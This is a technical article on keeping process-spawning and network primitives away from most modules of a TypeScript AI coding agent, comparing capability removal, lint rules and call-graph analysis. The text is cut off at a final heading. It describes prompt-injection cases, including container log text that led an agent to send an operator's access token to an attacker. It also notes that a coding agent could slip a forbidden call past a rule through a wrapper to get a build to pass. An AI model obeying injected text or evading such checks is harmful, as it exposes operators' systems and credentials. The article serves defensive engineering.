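# Confining dangerous tool primitives in AI agent codebases: capability removal and static rules

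## The two defences and what each can promise

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary code carries them out. The term has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a user's goals. Coding agents, which read a repository, run its tests and edit its files, are a common kind.

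The model only produces text. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes the loop that turns this text into effects. The model reads the conversation so far and proposes a tool call, giving the tool's name and concrete arguments. The surrounding program, or harness, runs the matching function and appends the result to the conversation, which the model then reads again.

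A few functions at the lowest level of the harness start processes, write files, open network connections or evaluate generated code. These basic functions are called dangerous primitives because they have effects outside the program. An agent without any of them could only produce text, so they have to stay somewhere, but a repository can keep them away from code that doesn't need them. This matters because tool code sits between the primitives and text of unknown origin. Bouras and colleagues trust only the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings. They treat file contents, command output and configuration files inside the project as untrusted. The model reads trusted and untrusted text in one stream, and it can follow instructions contained in the untrusted text, an attack called prompt injection. Bouras and colleagues therefore treat every tool call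 as an untrusted request.

Dangerous primitives can be confined by static rules or by capability removal. A static rule, usually a lint rule, is an automatic check that reads source code without running it and reports forbidden patterns, typically before a change merges. Capability removal arranges the program or the process so that particular code cannot reach a primitive at all. Because removal acts on running code rather than source text, it applies however the code was written.

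### An agent with 60 modules

Our example is a TypeScript agent that diagnoses failing tests. It runs on Node.js, which executes JavaScript outside a browser. TypeScript is an ordinary choice for a coding agent. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, lists Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI as TypeScript programs. The example agent's two tools are `run_tests`, which runs the project's test suite, and `fetch_page`, which retrieves documentation from the web. Only two of its 60 modules need a primitive. `process-runner.ts` starts the test process, and `http-client.ts` opens network connections for `fetch_page` and for requests to the model's provider. The other 58 do work such as assembling prompts, parsing model output and trimming long logs, and none of them should start a process.

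Any of them can, though. Adding `import { spawn } from "node:child_process"` at the top of the log trimmer makes the function available. Network access doesn't even need an import, since `fetch` is a global function in Node.js. The log trimmer has this power without anyone granting it, simply because it runs in the same process as everything else. This is called ambient authority.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define ambient authority as authority that its user exercises without selecting it. Their example is `open()` on Unix, where the caller passes a file name but no credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on who the caller is. The alternative is a capability, a reference that both names a resource and gives the power to use it. With capabilities, code cannot use a resource unless it has received a reference to it.

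Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) retells a 1977 incident that is the classic illustration of what goes wrong. On a shared computer at the firm Tymshare, the FORTRAN compiler had write access to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let any user name a file for debugging output. Someone gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler wrote to it even though the user had no right to touch that file. A tool function in an agent is in the same position as the compiler, and its arguments come from a model. Semgrep, whose own product is a static analysis tool, adds that an agent connected to several tool servers has the powers of all of them, so an instruction hidden in an e-mail can lead to a shell command.

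### What a clean result means

Suppose the team adds a lint rule that fails the build whenever a file other than `process-runner.ts` imports `node:child_process`. If the build passes, the team knows only that the scanner found no known pattern in the scanned files. To rule out other uses of `child_process`, both the list of patterns and the scope of the scan have to be complete. The list is incomplete if a module can call a helper that calls `spawn` on its behalf. The scope is incomplete if the rule covers only `src/`, because that leaves out installed packages, build scripts and code that the program generates as it runs.

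Capability removal can promise that the code holds no reference to the primitive and no permission to use it. This covers ways of writing the call that no rule author thought of, and modules not yet written. The promise depends on a sound boundary rather than a complete list of rules. No other object may leak the reference, and every route to the effect must pass the permission check. Real boundaries have gaps. For example, Node.js has an optional permission model that denies a process access to files, the network and child processes unless a start-up setting grants it. According to Node.js' *Permissions*, the file restrictions apply to the `node:fs` module, and a program may still access files by other means, such as `node:sqlite`.

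Bouras and colleagues state the corresponding assumptions for CapScope, their system for checking the model's proposed actions before they are executed. CapScope fixes which paths and commands the task may use before the agent reads any file contents, and each sub-agent later receives only part of those permissions. The guarantee holds if every effect passes through the check, the stored permissions are outside the model's reach, paths and commands are matched correctly, and only the host program can grant permissions. They tested CapScope and three looser policies in 300 runs on five Python repair tasks with planted instructions. The planted action went through in 3 of 75 runs under CapScope and in 33 to 47 of 75 under each of the other policies. Repairs succeeded about as often, in 68 of 75 runs under CapScope and 68 to 72 under the others. The test was small and run by the system's own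 designers, but the difference in how often the planted action went through was large.

They also note that a permitted test command runs whatever code the repository contains; `pytest`, for example, imports the project's modules. In the 60-module agent, taking `spawn` away from 58 modules therefore does not restrict the test process that `process-runner.ts` legitimately starts. That process needs separate limits, enforced by an operating-system sandbox.

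The two defences also fail in different ways. An incomplete rule produces a passing build that looks the same as a sound one. Removing too much capability makes a tool stop with an access error, possibly in front of a user. When a rule catches a violation, it flags the line before the change merges, whereas a runtime restriction reveals the problem only when that line runs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes enforced controls from advisory checks, and warns against relying on advisory checks alone where an effect must never happen automatically. A lint rule that blocks merging is an enforced control on the repository, but it does not restrict the running process.

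### The tool list, the imports and the process

"Restricting the agent" can mean restricting it at any of three levels, and a restriction at one level does not imply a restriction at the others.

| Level | What a restriction there limits | In the 60-module agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools on offer to the model | The calls that the model learns about | Leaving `run_tests` out of the tool list |
| Modules that tool code can import | The code that can get at a primitive | Only `process-runner.ts` can obtain `spawn` |
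| Powers of the process | The effects open to all code in the process | Starting Node.js without permission to create child processes |

Confusing the tool list with the levels below it has already caused a serious vulnerability. `mcp-server-kubernetes` lets agents operate Kubernetes clusters, which run containers across many machines. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its operators could set environment variables meant to allow only read-only tools, only non-destructive tools or only a named list. According to GitHub's *GHSA-CR22-WJX7-2W6M* (2026), the server applied these settings when a client asked which tools existed, but not when a client called one. In all three modes, `kubectl_delete` was missing from the list, but calling it directly by name still deleted a container group from a live test cluster.

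Version 3.6.0 fixed this by applying the same filter at the start of the call handler, which stops clients from reaching the delete function this way. The function is still in the program, however, and other code in the server could still reach it. The severity depended on the server process's privileges. Where the server ran with full administrative rights, which GitHub describes as common in development and staging environments, any client that could reach it could take over the cluster.

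Hiding tools still has some use. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor for coding agents that removes a temporary permission from the model's interface when the subtask ends and rejects any later attempt to use it. In one set of controlled tasks, PORTICO refused all 10 such attempts, while a comparison system that never revoked permissions allowed all 10. In a separate diagnostic of four episodes, letting the model formulate a wider range of requests under the same execution checks raised the number of blocked proposals from 67 to 84, but no forbidden action went through in either arrangement. The narrower interface spared the agent some futile attempts, and the execution checks blocked the forbidden actions. PORTICO's guarantees cover only calls that pass through the monitor, so they don't cover a log trimmer that imports `spawn` for itself.

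Process-level permissions also cannot replace module-level restrictions. With the permission model on, the 60-module agent needs `--allow-child-process` for its test runner and `--allow-net` for its web client. Both flags apply to the whole process, so the 58 modules that need neither power receive both. To limit each power to the module that needs it, the team has to restrict access inside the program or move the test runner and the web client into their own processes. The harness itself does not help because, as OpenAI points out, isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it.

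### Mistakes, drift and hostile material

Which defence is worth the effort depends on where the forbidden call comes from. The simplest source is a mistake, such as a developer calling `git` from the formatter to put the current commit hash in a log line. People who make this mistake use the ordinary import and function name, so a lint rule catches most of them, and its message can point to `process-runner.ts`. The Node.js permission model also suits this case. The Node.js project calls it a "seat belt", meant to stop trusted code from unintentionally using resources it hasn't been granted access to.

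Drift is slower. One exception gets in, later code copies it, and after a year the boundary exists only in the documentation. Coding agents speed this up. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an OpenAI team that let its coding agent Codex write an entire product, about a million lines in five months. Codex copied patterns it found in the repository, including poor ones, and the team at first spent every Friday cleaning up. The team also relied on custom lint rules and structural tests to enforce the allowed directions of dependency between modules, and it put repair instructions for the agent in the error messages. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* also describes such messages as particularly powerful feedback.

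That is a good reason to use static rules against drift, though Lopopolo doesn't count violations before and after, and the rules served architecture more than security. But a coding agent that has to get a build to pass may, without any bad intent, move the forbidden call into a helper that the rule doesn't recognise. Removing the primitive prevents this, because the new helper can't call it either.

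Hostile material can arrive as input or as code. Hostile input works through the model, so it needs no forbidden line in the source. GitLab's advisory database describes a later flaw in the same Kubernetes server, fixed in version 3.7.0. In the demonstration, text in a container's logs led an agent running on Claude Haiku to misuse a tool it was allowed to use. The `kubectl` command then sent its requests, along with the operator's access token, to the attacker's address. No import rule would have caught this, because the call went through the proper module. Limiting what such a module can do gives better protection, for example by allowing only a fixed test command or by making a web client refuse internal addresses.

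A hostile dependency is worse, because its author can choose a spelling that the rule does not list, and the rule probably isn't applied to installed packages anyway. NodeSource's *Blocking Install Scripts Is Not a Silver Bullet* quotes the Node.js threat model, under which packages from the npm registry inherit all the privileges of the user who runs the program. Node.js treats the code it executes as trusted, and according to its documentation, malicious code can bypass the permission model. The boundary against a hostile package therefore has to be outside Node.js, in the operating system.

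## Why text and syntax rules miss wrappers and indirect paths

Static rules work best against mistakes and drift, but ordinary code gets past them even when nobody is trying to evade them. A rule can check a file's text or its parsed structure, and the two approaches miss different things.

Suppose that `process-runner.ts` starts the test suite with `exec`, one of several process-starting functions in Node.js' `child_process` module. Deno, another JavaScript runtime, offers the same function. According to Deno's *function exec*, `exec` starts a shell and passes it a command string, and the shell interprets any special characters in that string. A single call can therefore do whatever the agent's user account could do from a terminal. The team wants `process-runner.ts` to be the owner module, the only module allowed to use this primitive, so the rule has to cover the other 59 modules.

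### How a regular expression matches

The simplest static rule is a text search with a regular expression, or regex, a pattern that describes a sequence of characters. To find calls to `exec`, the team might write `exec\(`, which matches the text `exec(`. The backslash is needed because a bare parenthesis has a special meaning in regex.

A scanner that uses a regex to search for the text `exec(` will report the line `const out = exec("git status");`. It will miss `execSync("git status")`, which also starts a process, because the character after `exec` is an `S` instead of a parenthesis.

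This procedure ignores the rules of JavaScript, so it matches the comment `// don't call exec() here` and the error message `"exec() failed"`. A developer wrote on DEV Community that their regex scanner, on its first run against a popular repository, flagged `rm -rf /`, the Unix command for deleting everything, as high severity. The line was a comment in a file whose whole purpose was to block that command. The developer then added two checks of the surrounding context, in about forty lines of JavaScript.

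Removing comments before the search doesn't stop `exec\(` from matching `pattern.exec(text)`. MDN's *RegExp.prototype.exec()* explains that this JavaScript regular expression method searches a string for a match and returns the result. It doesn't start a process. The log trimmer probably contains many such calls, since it searches text for timestamps and stack traces. At least one published tool has the same problem. engineering-advanced-skills' *Security Guidance Hook*, an add-on for Claude Code, blocks edits that contain any of a list of substrings, including `exec(`. Going by that list, the hook would stop Claude Code from adding a harmless text search.

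The team could require that no dot comes before `exec`. That removes the false alarm, but the rule then misses `childProcess.exec(command)`, the form code uses after importing the whole module under one name. React Doctor's *react-doctor/command-execution-input-risk*, a code scanner rule, excludes method calls such as `regex.exec(...)` and `store.query.exec(...)`, then adds back a few likely names such as `cp.exec`. This works as long as developers choose names on the list.

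### How a syntax-tree rule matches

ESLint, a widely used JavaScript linter, parses each file before it applies any rules. The parser first groups characters into tokens. It leaves comments out of the program structure and turns each string into a single token, whatever the string contains. It then arranges the tokens into a syntax tree, whose nodes have types such as import, call or function.

For example, `import { exec as run } from "node:child_process"` becomes an `ImportDeclaration` node that holds the module name. A child node records that the module's `exec` has the local name `run`. A later `run("git status")` becomes a `CallExpression` node, with `run` as the function and the string as its argument.

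The linter walks through this tree and, at each node, calls the rules registered for that type of node. A rule can be very short. *no-dynamic-require*, which reports module names computed at run time, registers for `CallExpression` nodes. It skips any call whose first argument is missing or is a fixed string. It reports any other call if the function is `require`, JavaScript's older way of loading a module.

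A rule against `exec` can examine imports or calls. An import restriction ignores calls altogether and compares the module name in each import with a list. ESLint's *no-restricted-imports* is the standard rule of this kind. Leaving out the parser set-up for TypeScript, the team's configuration could look like this:

```js
const message = "Use runSuite from process-runner.ts.";

export default [
  {
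    files: ["src/**/*.ts"],
    rules: {
      "no-restricted-imports": ["error", {
        paths: [
          { name: "child_process", message },
          { name: "node:child_process", message },
        ],
      }],
    },
  },
  {
    files: ["src/process-runner.ts"],
    rules: { "no-restricted-imports": "off" },
  },
];
```

The list needs both entries because Node.js accepts both spellings and ESLint compares paths exactly. For instance, restricting `import-foo` doesn't restrict `import-foo/bar`. The rule can also restrict individual names from a module, but forbidding only `exec` would leave `spawn` and `execFile` available. It would also allow TypeScript's `import cp = require("node:child_process")`, because ESLint can restrict that form only for whole modules.

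A call-based rule also has to connect the function in a call with the module it came from. Deslint's *no-shell-injection* separates `child_process.exec` from `pattern.exec` by requiring either a bare `exec(...)` or an object that it has identified as `child_process`. eslint-plugin-sdl-2's *no-child-process-exec* covers `exec` when a file imports it by name, extracts it from a `require` call or calls it through a namespace import such as `childProcess.exec(...)`. By contrast, eslint-plugin-node-security's *detect-child-process* lists `const cp = require('child_process')` followed by `cp.exec(...)` among its known misses. That pattern is very common in Node.js code, so it is worth testing a rule on a few everyday forms before assuming it covers what its name suggests.

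These call-based rules are also meant to prevent command injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a shell command, rather than to limit which files can start processes. eslint-plugin-sdl-2 therefore recommends `spawn` and `execFile`, which take the program and its arguments separately. But if a team wants only one file to start processes, a log trimmer in another file that calls `execFile` still violates that policy. The import restriction is the better starting point for confinement because it covers the whole `child_process` module.

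### Seven ways to reach exec

In every row of the table, `log-trimmer.ts` runs `git rev-parse HEAD` to obtain the current commit hash. Both rules cover every file except `process-runner.ts`.

| How the log trimmer starts `git` | Regex for `exec(` | Import restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | Finds it | Finds it |
| Renamed import | Misses it | Finds it |
| Function stored in a variable | Misses it | Finds the import |
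| Re-export by an internal file | Finds it if the name is still `exec` | Finds the re-export, misses the log trimmer |
| Wrapper in the owner module | Misses it | Misses it |
| Module loaded dynamically | Finds it if the call still contains `exec(` | Misses it |
| Third-party package | Misses execa, finds ShellJS | Misses it |

In a direct call, the file imports `exec` from `node:child_process` and calls `exec("git rev-parse HEAD")`. The regex matches the call, and the import restriction matches the import.

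**Renamed import.** The file contains `import { exec as run } from "node:child_process"` and later `run("git rev-parse HEAD")`. The regex matches neither line, because it needs a parenthesis right after `exec`. The import has a space there, and the call doesn't contain `exec`. The import restriction still reports the import, because it compares the module name, which renaming doesn't change. Even if the rule listed only the name `exec`, ESLint would report this line, because it checks the exported name, not the local one. It would also report `import * as childProcess`, since the resulting object includes `exec`.

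**Function stored in a variable.** Node.js programmers often write `const execAsync = promisify(exec)`, which creates a version of `exec` that works with `await`, and then call `execAsync("git rev-parse HEAD")`. The regex matches neither line, because `exec` is followed by a closing parenthesis in the first and by an `A` in the second. The import restriction catches this file only because the file has to import `exec` before storing it. If `process-runner.ts` passed `exec` to the log trimmer as an argument, the restriction would find no import to report in the log trimmer.

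An internal file, `shell.ts`, re-exports `exec` with `export { exec } from "node:child_process"`, and the log trimmer imports `exec` from `./shell`. The regex finds nothing in `shell.ts` but matches the call in the log trimmer. If `shell.ts` exports the function as `run`, the regex finds nothing in either file. ESLint treats a re-export like an import, so it reports `shell.ts` and the build fails. However, it doesn't report imports from `./shell`. Once somebody grants `shell.ts` an exception, or moves the re-export into `process-runner.ts`, every file that uses the re-export passes.

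A wrapper is a function that calls a primitive on behalf of its callers. Here `process-runner.ts` exports `runCommand(command)`, which passes its argument straight to `exec`. The log trimmer imports it from `./process-runner` and calls `runCommand("git rev-parse HEAD")`. The log trimmer contains neither the text `exec(` nor a restricted module name, so the rules miss this call. Both the text and the module name are in `process-runner.ts`, where the rules are off.

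JavaScript can also load a module dynamically, while the program runs, with `const childProcess = await import("node:child_process")`. The log trimmer then calls `childProcess.exec("git rev-parse HEAD")`, which the regex matches because it contains `exec(`. The import restriction misses the module load because the parser produces an `ImportExpression` node instead of an `ImportDeclaration`. ESLint documents this limit: "It applies to static imports only, not dynamic ones." Oxc's *eslint/no-restricted-imports*, a version of the rule for a faster linter, has the same limit. Neither check catches code that extracts the function and renames it, with `const { exec: run } = await import("node:child_process")`.

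**Third-party packages.** The package execa starts processes through a function of the same name. The regex misses `execa("git", ["rev-parse", "HEAD"])` because an `a` follows `exec`. ShellJS, another package, has a method that its *Security guidelines* write as `shell.exec()`, which the regex catches only because of its name. The import restriction misses both packages because neither module name is on the list.

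The plugin eslint-plugin-node-security recommends execa as the safer replacement for `exec`. That is reasonable advice against command injection, but a team that follows it will start processes through calls that a restriction on `child_process` doesn't catch. The team can add `execa` and `shelljs` to the list, but it would still need to know which other packages start processes, and this isn't always clear from their names. For example, a Git client library may run the `git` program behind functions named `log` and `commit`.

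It is safer to forbid all third-party packages except a few named ones. ESLint can express this with negated patterns or with a regex that uses lookahead, which checks the text that follows without consuming it. Oxc warns that its regex engine doesn't support lookahead, so a team that changes linters has to check that such a restriction still works. An approved package can still contain a path to `child_process`, so somebody has to inspect each package before approving it.

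### Companion rules for dynamic loading

In 2020, users asked ESLint to extend `no-restricted-imports` to `import()`. Lightrun's *Make no-restricted-imports apply to dynamic imports* reproduces part of the discussion, including a technical objection. A static import always names its module with a fixed string, but `import()` accepts any expression, so a linter often cannot know which module the program will load. A rule could check only fixed strings, but users might then expect an error on an import such as `` import(`foo/${bar}`) `` and not get one. The rule also could not easily restrict one function from a module, because `import()` returns all of the module's functions.

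A workaround from the discussion still suits this purpose. ESLint's general `no-restricted-syntax` rule reports any node that matches a selector. For the example agent, the selector would be `ImportExpression > Literal.source[value=/^(node:)?child_process$/]`, which matches a dynamic import whose source is the literal string `child_process` or `node:child_process`.

Other tools have built-in checks for modules loaded at run time. Sarj's *no-restricted-library-load* exists because such loading can bypass a policy on static imports. It covers dynamic imports with fixed names, ordinary `require` calls and TypeScript's `import x = require(...)`. The linter Biome's *noRestrictedImports* covers `import('...')` and `require()` as well as static imports, so a team using Biome may not need a separate rule for them.

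A list of forbidden names can catch imports with fixed names. But an agent may well load its tools on demand with `` import(`./tools/${name}.js`) ``, and you can't tell from the list what that line loads. The usual answer is to forbid computed names altogether. Oxc's *import/no-dynamic-require* does this because static tools may be unable to resolve them. The version whose source code appears above checks `require` by default and `import()` only when the `esmodule` option is on. React Doctor's *react-doctor/no-dynamic-import-path* reports both forms for an unrelated reason: a fixed path lets the build tool split the program into smaller downloads. This rule only gives a warning by default, so a team that wants it as a security boundary has to raise its severity. Oxc's *typescript/no-require-imports* is stricter and forbids all `require` calls.

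Checking fixed module names and banning computed ones together block the dynamic-loading path in the files the linter scans. But if the agent loads tools on demand, the file that loads them needs an exception to the ban, and it can then load any module whose name it receives, including `child_process`.

### Whatever the exempt file exports will pass

The same difficulty arises with `exec`. The agent needs it to run tests, so at least one file has to be exempt. Outside that file, the rules match the primitive by its name or source module. A function exported by `process-runner.ts` has a new name and a new source module, so calls to it pass whatever the function does. A better parser wouldn't change this, because the log trimmer's code contains only a permitted import and a call to an unlisted function.

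The rule's value therefore depends on what the exempt file exports. Consider two functions that `process-runner.ts` might offer:

```ts
export function runCommand(command: string) {
  return exec(command);
}

const suites = new Map([
  ["unit", "npm run test:unit"],
  ["integration", "npm run test:integration"],
]);

export function runSuite(name: string) {
  const command = suites.get(name);
  if (command === undefined) throw new Error("Unknown test suite");
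  return exec(command);
}
```

Any module that imports `runCommand` can do everything it could have done with `exec`, so a developer can turn a forbidden call into a permitted one by changing the function name. A caller of `runSuite`, however, can start only one of two commands. Both functions take a string, and neither the regex nor the import restriction distinguishes between them.

`runSuite` has to check `name` at run time. A TypeScript type could restrict `name` to `"unit"` or `"integration"`, but the compiler removes types, and the value may come from a language model. The `Map` lookup rejects any other name.

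Many wrappers are somewhere between these two. A wrapper that always runs the same program but accepts free arguments sometimes allows more than it appears to. *Avoiding Command Injection in Node.js* gives the example of the Unix program `find`, which has options for reading and writing arbitrary files. A user who controls its arguments could take over the whole system, even though the wrapper calls `spawn` or `execFile` without a shell. To judge a wrapper, a reviewer has to work out what a caller can still do with it, which takes some knowledge of the program it runs.

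Wrappers can mislead human callers as well. *Unsafe shell command constructed from library input*, a page in the documentation for CodeQL, GitHub's code analysis tool, shows an exported function `download(path, callback)` that appends `path` to a `wget` command and passes the result to `exec`. Someone who calls `download` may supply text from a user without realising that a shell will interpret it. The wrapper may also be a separate program. In CodeQL's *Indirect uncontrolled command line*, a call to `execFile` looks safe but passes a remote user's input to a script, which passes it to `exec`.

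Rule authors know about this limitation. eslint-plugin-sdl-2 does not analyze wrappers that call `exec` internally. eslint-plugin-node-security lists `runCommand(userInput)` as undetected and recommends applying the rule to the wrapper's own code. That helps if the wrapper is in an overlooked file. If it is in the owner module, the rule reports the `exec` call, the team exempts it as the one legitimate place for that call, and all the callers of `runCommand` remain unexamined.

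The team could also restrict `runCommand` with a second ESLint entry that forbids importing that name from any path containing `process-runner`, except in `run-tests.ts`, the file that defines the agent's test tool. But `run-tests.ts` could then export a function that calls `runCommand`, and that function would need a restriction too. The team can stop adding restrictions only when it reaches a function so narrow that it would let any module call it. The team also needs to know that `runCommand` leads to `exec`, which call-graph and data-flow analysis can help show.

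A rule can also miss calls because of how it defines its exemption. Sarj's *no-raw-fetch-outside-clients* applies the owner-module idea to network requests by forbidding calls to the global `fetch` outside client modules, which are supposed to handle retries, time limits and error statuses for the rest of the codebase. The rule exempts files whose names match certain regular expressions, so a developer or coding agent can create a new exempt file without anyone approving a change to the lint configuration. Naming the exact file, as in the configuration above, avoids this.

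### A keyword rule for agent tools

React Doctor's *react-doctor/agent-tool-capability-risk* is a rule written specifically for agents. It looks for tool definitions that might give a model access to a shell, files or the network. It works in three steps:

1. It selects production files in a directory named `agents`, `tools` or `mcp`, or with one of the words agent, tool or mcp in the file name.
2. It checks whether the file defines a tool, by looking for text such as `tool({`, `createTool(` or `new DynamicTool(`.
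3. It removes comments and searches the rest of the file for keywords. The list includes `exec`, `spawn`, `child_process`, `eval`, `readFile`, `writeFile`, `fetch`, `axios` and `sandbox`.

The rule issues a warning if a file meets all these conditions. React Doctor describes the method as a "file-level co-occurrence heuristic, not data-flow". The tool definition and the keyword only have to be in the same file, and the rule doesn't check whether the tool uses the function. A file that defines a harmless tool and separately reads a settings file could therefore trigger a warning. A tool that sends its work to a sandbox can also trigger one because of the word `sandbox`.

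For this reason React Doctor publishes a validation step with the rule. Before changing anything, the reviewer has to confirm that the dangerous function is part of the tool's handler and that the tool's input can reach it. If the tool already checks its arguments against a list of permitted values and limits what the function can do, the reviewer should reject the warning. React Doctor defines separate outcomes for cases where evidence is still missing or unobtainable. A reviewer who accepts a confirmed risk records who authorised the waiver, the evidence for it and when it expires, and React Doctor does not count the waiver as a pass. These steps are justified because a match, in React Doctor's words, "proves only that the detector's modeled source pattern matched".

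Validation can sort out false alarms, but it can't help with files that produce no warning. Suppose `tools/run-tests.ts` defines `run_tests` with `createTool(` and passes the model's text to `runCommand`. The file contains none of the listed keywords, so the rule doesn't flag it. Yet the rule does flag a safer tool that checks an address against a short list of approved hosts and then calls `fetch` directly. React Doctor's *react-doctor/mcp-tool-capability-risk*, a related rule for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, also requires its patterns to occur together in one file, so a project that registers its tools in one file and implements them in others can easily avoid it by accident.

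Rules can also miss dangerous calls because of where the code is stored. The React Doctor rule on command execution skips directories named `tools`, on the assumption that they contain developer scripts that web users can't reach. That is true in many repositories, but in an agent's repository `tools` is a natural place for the functions the model can call, which take their arguments from the kind of untrusted text the rule is meant to guard against. A team that installs both rules has to change this default or keep its tool code somewhere else.

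### Why the rules are still useful

Static rules are worth using despite these gaps because they take very little to run. Anthropic's *Security Guidance*, a plugin for Claude Code with 241,800 listed installs, includes a plain pattern match that runs whenever Claude edits a file. Its patterns include `child_process.exec` and `eval(`. According to Anthropic, this check calls no model and adds no usage cost. Claude gets the warning immediately after the edit and can fix the line in its next step, before a human reviewer opens the change. The check doesn't block anything, so Anthropic recommends adding a blocking hook or a build check for rules that must hold.

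For a deeper review, the same plugin uses a separate model call to examine each commit Claude makes and read the surrounding code, including callers. This review could in principle trace `runCommand` into `process-runner.ts`, but it uses paid model calls, runs at most 20 times an hour and, as Anthropic acknowledges, can miss issues. A lint rule produces the same result for the same code and can run on every file in every build.

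Writing a rule for a single repository now also takes little work. Lopopolo's *Harness Engineering* describes an OpenAI project in which Codex wrote even the custom linters. This makes it realistic to write a rule for one boundary in one codebase, instead of relying on general-purpose rules that don't account for `process-runner.ts`.

False alarms are a bigger problem for broad rules than for the import restriction. The maintainers of eslint-plugin-security, a general set of Node.js rules, warn that it produces many false positives that a human has to sort through. An import of `child_process` in the wrong file, however, is nearly always a real violation. The main exception is a type-only import such as `import type { ChildProcess }`, which the TypeScript compiler removes, so the file can't use it to start processes. ESLint reports these imports by default, but the `allowTypeImports` option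 permits them.

Honest mistakes usually involve the ordinary import, which the import restriction catches even when the developer renames the function or wraps it in `promisify`. The paths it misses generally depend on something already in the codebase, such as a broad wrapper, an unlisted package or a habit of loading modules dynamically.

The wording of the error message also matters. ESLint appends the team's own text to its standard message, and the configuration above uses that text to name `runSuite`. If the text were only "use `process-runner.ts`", people would go to a file that also exports `runCommand`, and calling `runCommand` would be the quickest way to fix the build.

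## Listing every path to a dangerous primitive

To find wrappers such as `runCommand`, which the lint rules miss, a team has to start at the primitives and work outwards to all the code that can reach them. The result is an inventory with one entry for each path. Building it takes six steps:

1. List the primitives that the language, its standard library and common packages offer.
2. Find every direct use in the repository.
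3. Follow the callers of each use, and their callers in turn, through a call graph.
4. Trace which values on each path come from the model.
5. Repeat the search in the installed packages.
6. Record who needs each path and why.

A finished inventory can still omit paths, because the available tools miss some calls. Anyone relying on a claim that nothing else reaches `exec` should know how those tools produce it.

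### Primitives and direct uses

In Node.js, `node:child_process` and `node:cluster` start processes, while `node:fs` and `node:sqlite` write files. Code can reach the network through the globals `fetch` and `WebSocket` or through modules such as `node:http`, `node:https`, `node:net` and `node:tls`. `eval`, `new Function` and `node:vm` run strings as code.

Packages add further capabilities. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, a preprint on AI agent code, Cui (2026) also searches for browser and desktop automation, database operations, credential access and external tool calls, and these categories make a useful checklist.

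To find direct uses, the team can run its import restriction and its rules for dynamic loading with every exemption turned off. `process-runner.ts` then appears in the results like any other file. The globals `fetch` and `eval` need their own rules.

### Following callers through a call graph

A call graph has a node for each function and an edge from `a` to `b` if `a` may call `b`. Part of the example agent's graph looks like this:

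```text
dispatch --> runTests --> runCommand --> exec
trimLog  --> runCommand
runSuite --> exec
```

`dispatch` is the harness function that runs whichever tool the model calls. `runTests` implements the `run_tests` tool, and `trimLog` is part of the log trimmer.

To build the graph, a program parses every file and looks up the function named in each call. In the log trimmer, `runCommand` is imported from `./process-runner`, so the program finds the function that `process-runner.ts` exports and adds an edge from `trimLog` to `runCommand`. Renamed imports and re-exports only add steps to this lookup.

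Functions stored in variables or objects need a second structure, a flow graph. *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (Chakraborty, Olivares and colleagues, 2022) describes one whose nodes are functions, variables, object properties and call sites. An edge means the program may copy a function from one place to the next. If a path leads from a function to a call site, the call graph gets an edge to that function.

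An agent's dispatcher is a hard case for this method:

```ts
const tools = { run_tests: runTests, fetch_page: fetchPage };

function dispatch(call: ToolCall) {
  return tools[call.name](call.args);
}
```

The flow graph connects `runTests` to the property `run_tests`. If the dispatcher contained `tools.run_tests(call.args)`, another edge would connect the property to the call. But the dispatcher chooses the property using `call.name`, which gets its value only when the program runs, and many analysers add no edge for such a call.

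Once the graph exists, the team searches it backwards from `exec`, collecting its callers, then their callers, until no new functions appear. This search finds `runTests` and `trimLog`, which the lint rules miss. But it puts both on the same list, even though `trimLog` runs a fixed command and `runTests` may run any command the model supplies.

### Which values come from the model

Data-flow analysis, or taint analysis, can separate the two. The team specifies the sources, where untrusted values enter the program, and the sinks, where those values could do harm. Here the sources are tool-call arguments, and the sink is the command passed to `exec`. The analyser marks each source value and follows the mark through assignments, string concatenation, function arguments and return values.

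If `runTests` contains `return runCommand(args.command)`, the mark starts on `args.command`, passes to the parameter `command` of `runCommand` and reaches `exec`. The command in `trimLog` is the constant `"git rev-parse HEAD"`, so no mark reaches `exec`. An analyser can store a summary of `runCommand`, such as "the first argument reaches `exec`", and apply it at each call instead of analysing the function again for every caller.

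Cui describes three tools that contain the same command-execution call. The first passes the model's input to the command, the second overwrites the input with a constant before the command runs, and the third checks the input against a list of allowed values. All three look the same in a call graph. Data-flow analysis clears the tool with the constant, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the third tool's list is strict enough.

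The trace stops at the model. Text that `fetch_page` retrieves enters the conversation, and the model may copy some of it into the arguments of `run_tests`, but no line of code connects the two. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (*ACaM*, 2026) tried to fill this gap for Pysa, a taint analyser for Python, by describing the model as a function whose output depends on its input. Pysa's average score for reconstructing planted leaks fell from 0.342 to 0.225 out of 1, which they attribute to noise from the approximation. For an inventory, it is simpler to mark every argument of every tool call as untrusted, as Bouras and colleagues do.

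### Why no analysis finds exactly the right paths

No algorithm can determine for every program whether a particular call ever runs. If one could, it could also determine whether any given program finishes, because we could add a call to `exec` after the program's last line, which would run only if everything before it finished. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether every program finishes. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack.

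An analysis can still produce a sound call graph, which contains every call that can happen, along with some that can't. Linking every function to every other would be sound, but the backward search from `exec` would then return the whole program. Real tools have a milder version of this problem. Chakraborty and colleagues tested one analysis that found nearly all the calls in a small React application, but less than 5% of the edges it reported matched calls in their recorded run.

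Most practical tools therefore leave out some of the language features that are hardest to analyse, such as `eval`. Livshits and colleagues called this compromise "soundiness". *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) summarises their argument that practical whole-program analyses are unsound by design, and that researchers should therefore compare the results with observed behaviour and report the consequences of the omissions.

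A path in the graph is a reason to look at the code, but a path may be missing only because the tool skipped a language feature.

### How many calls the tools miss

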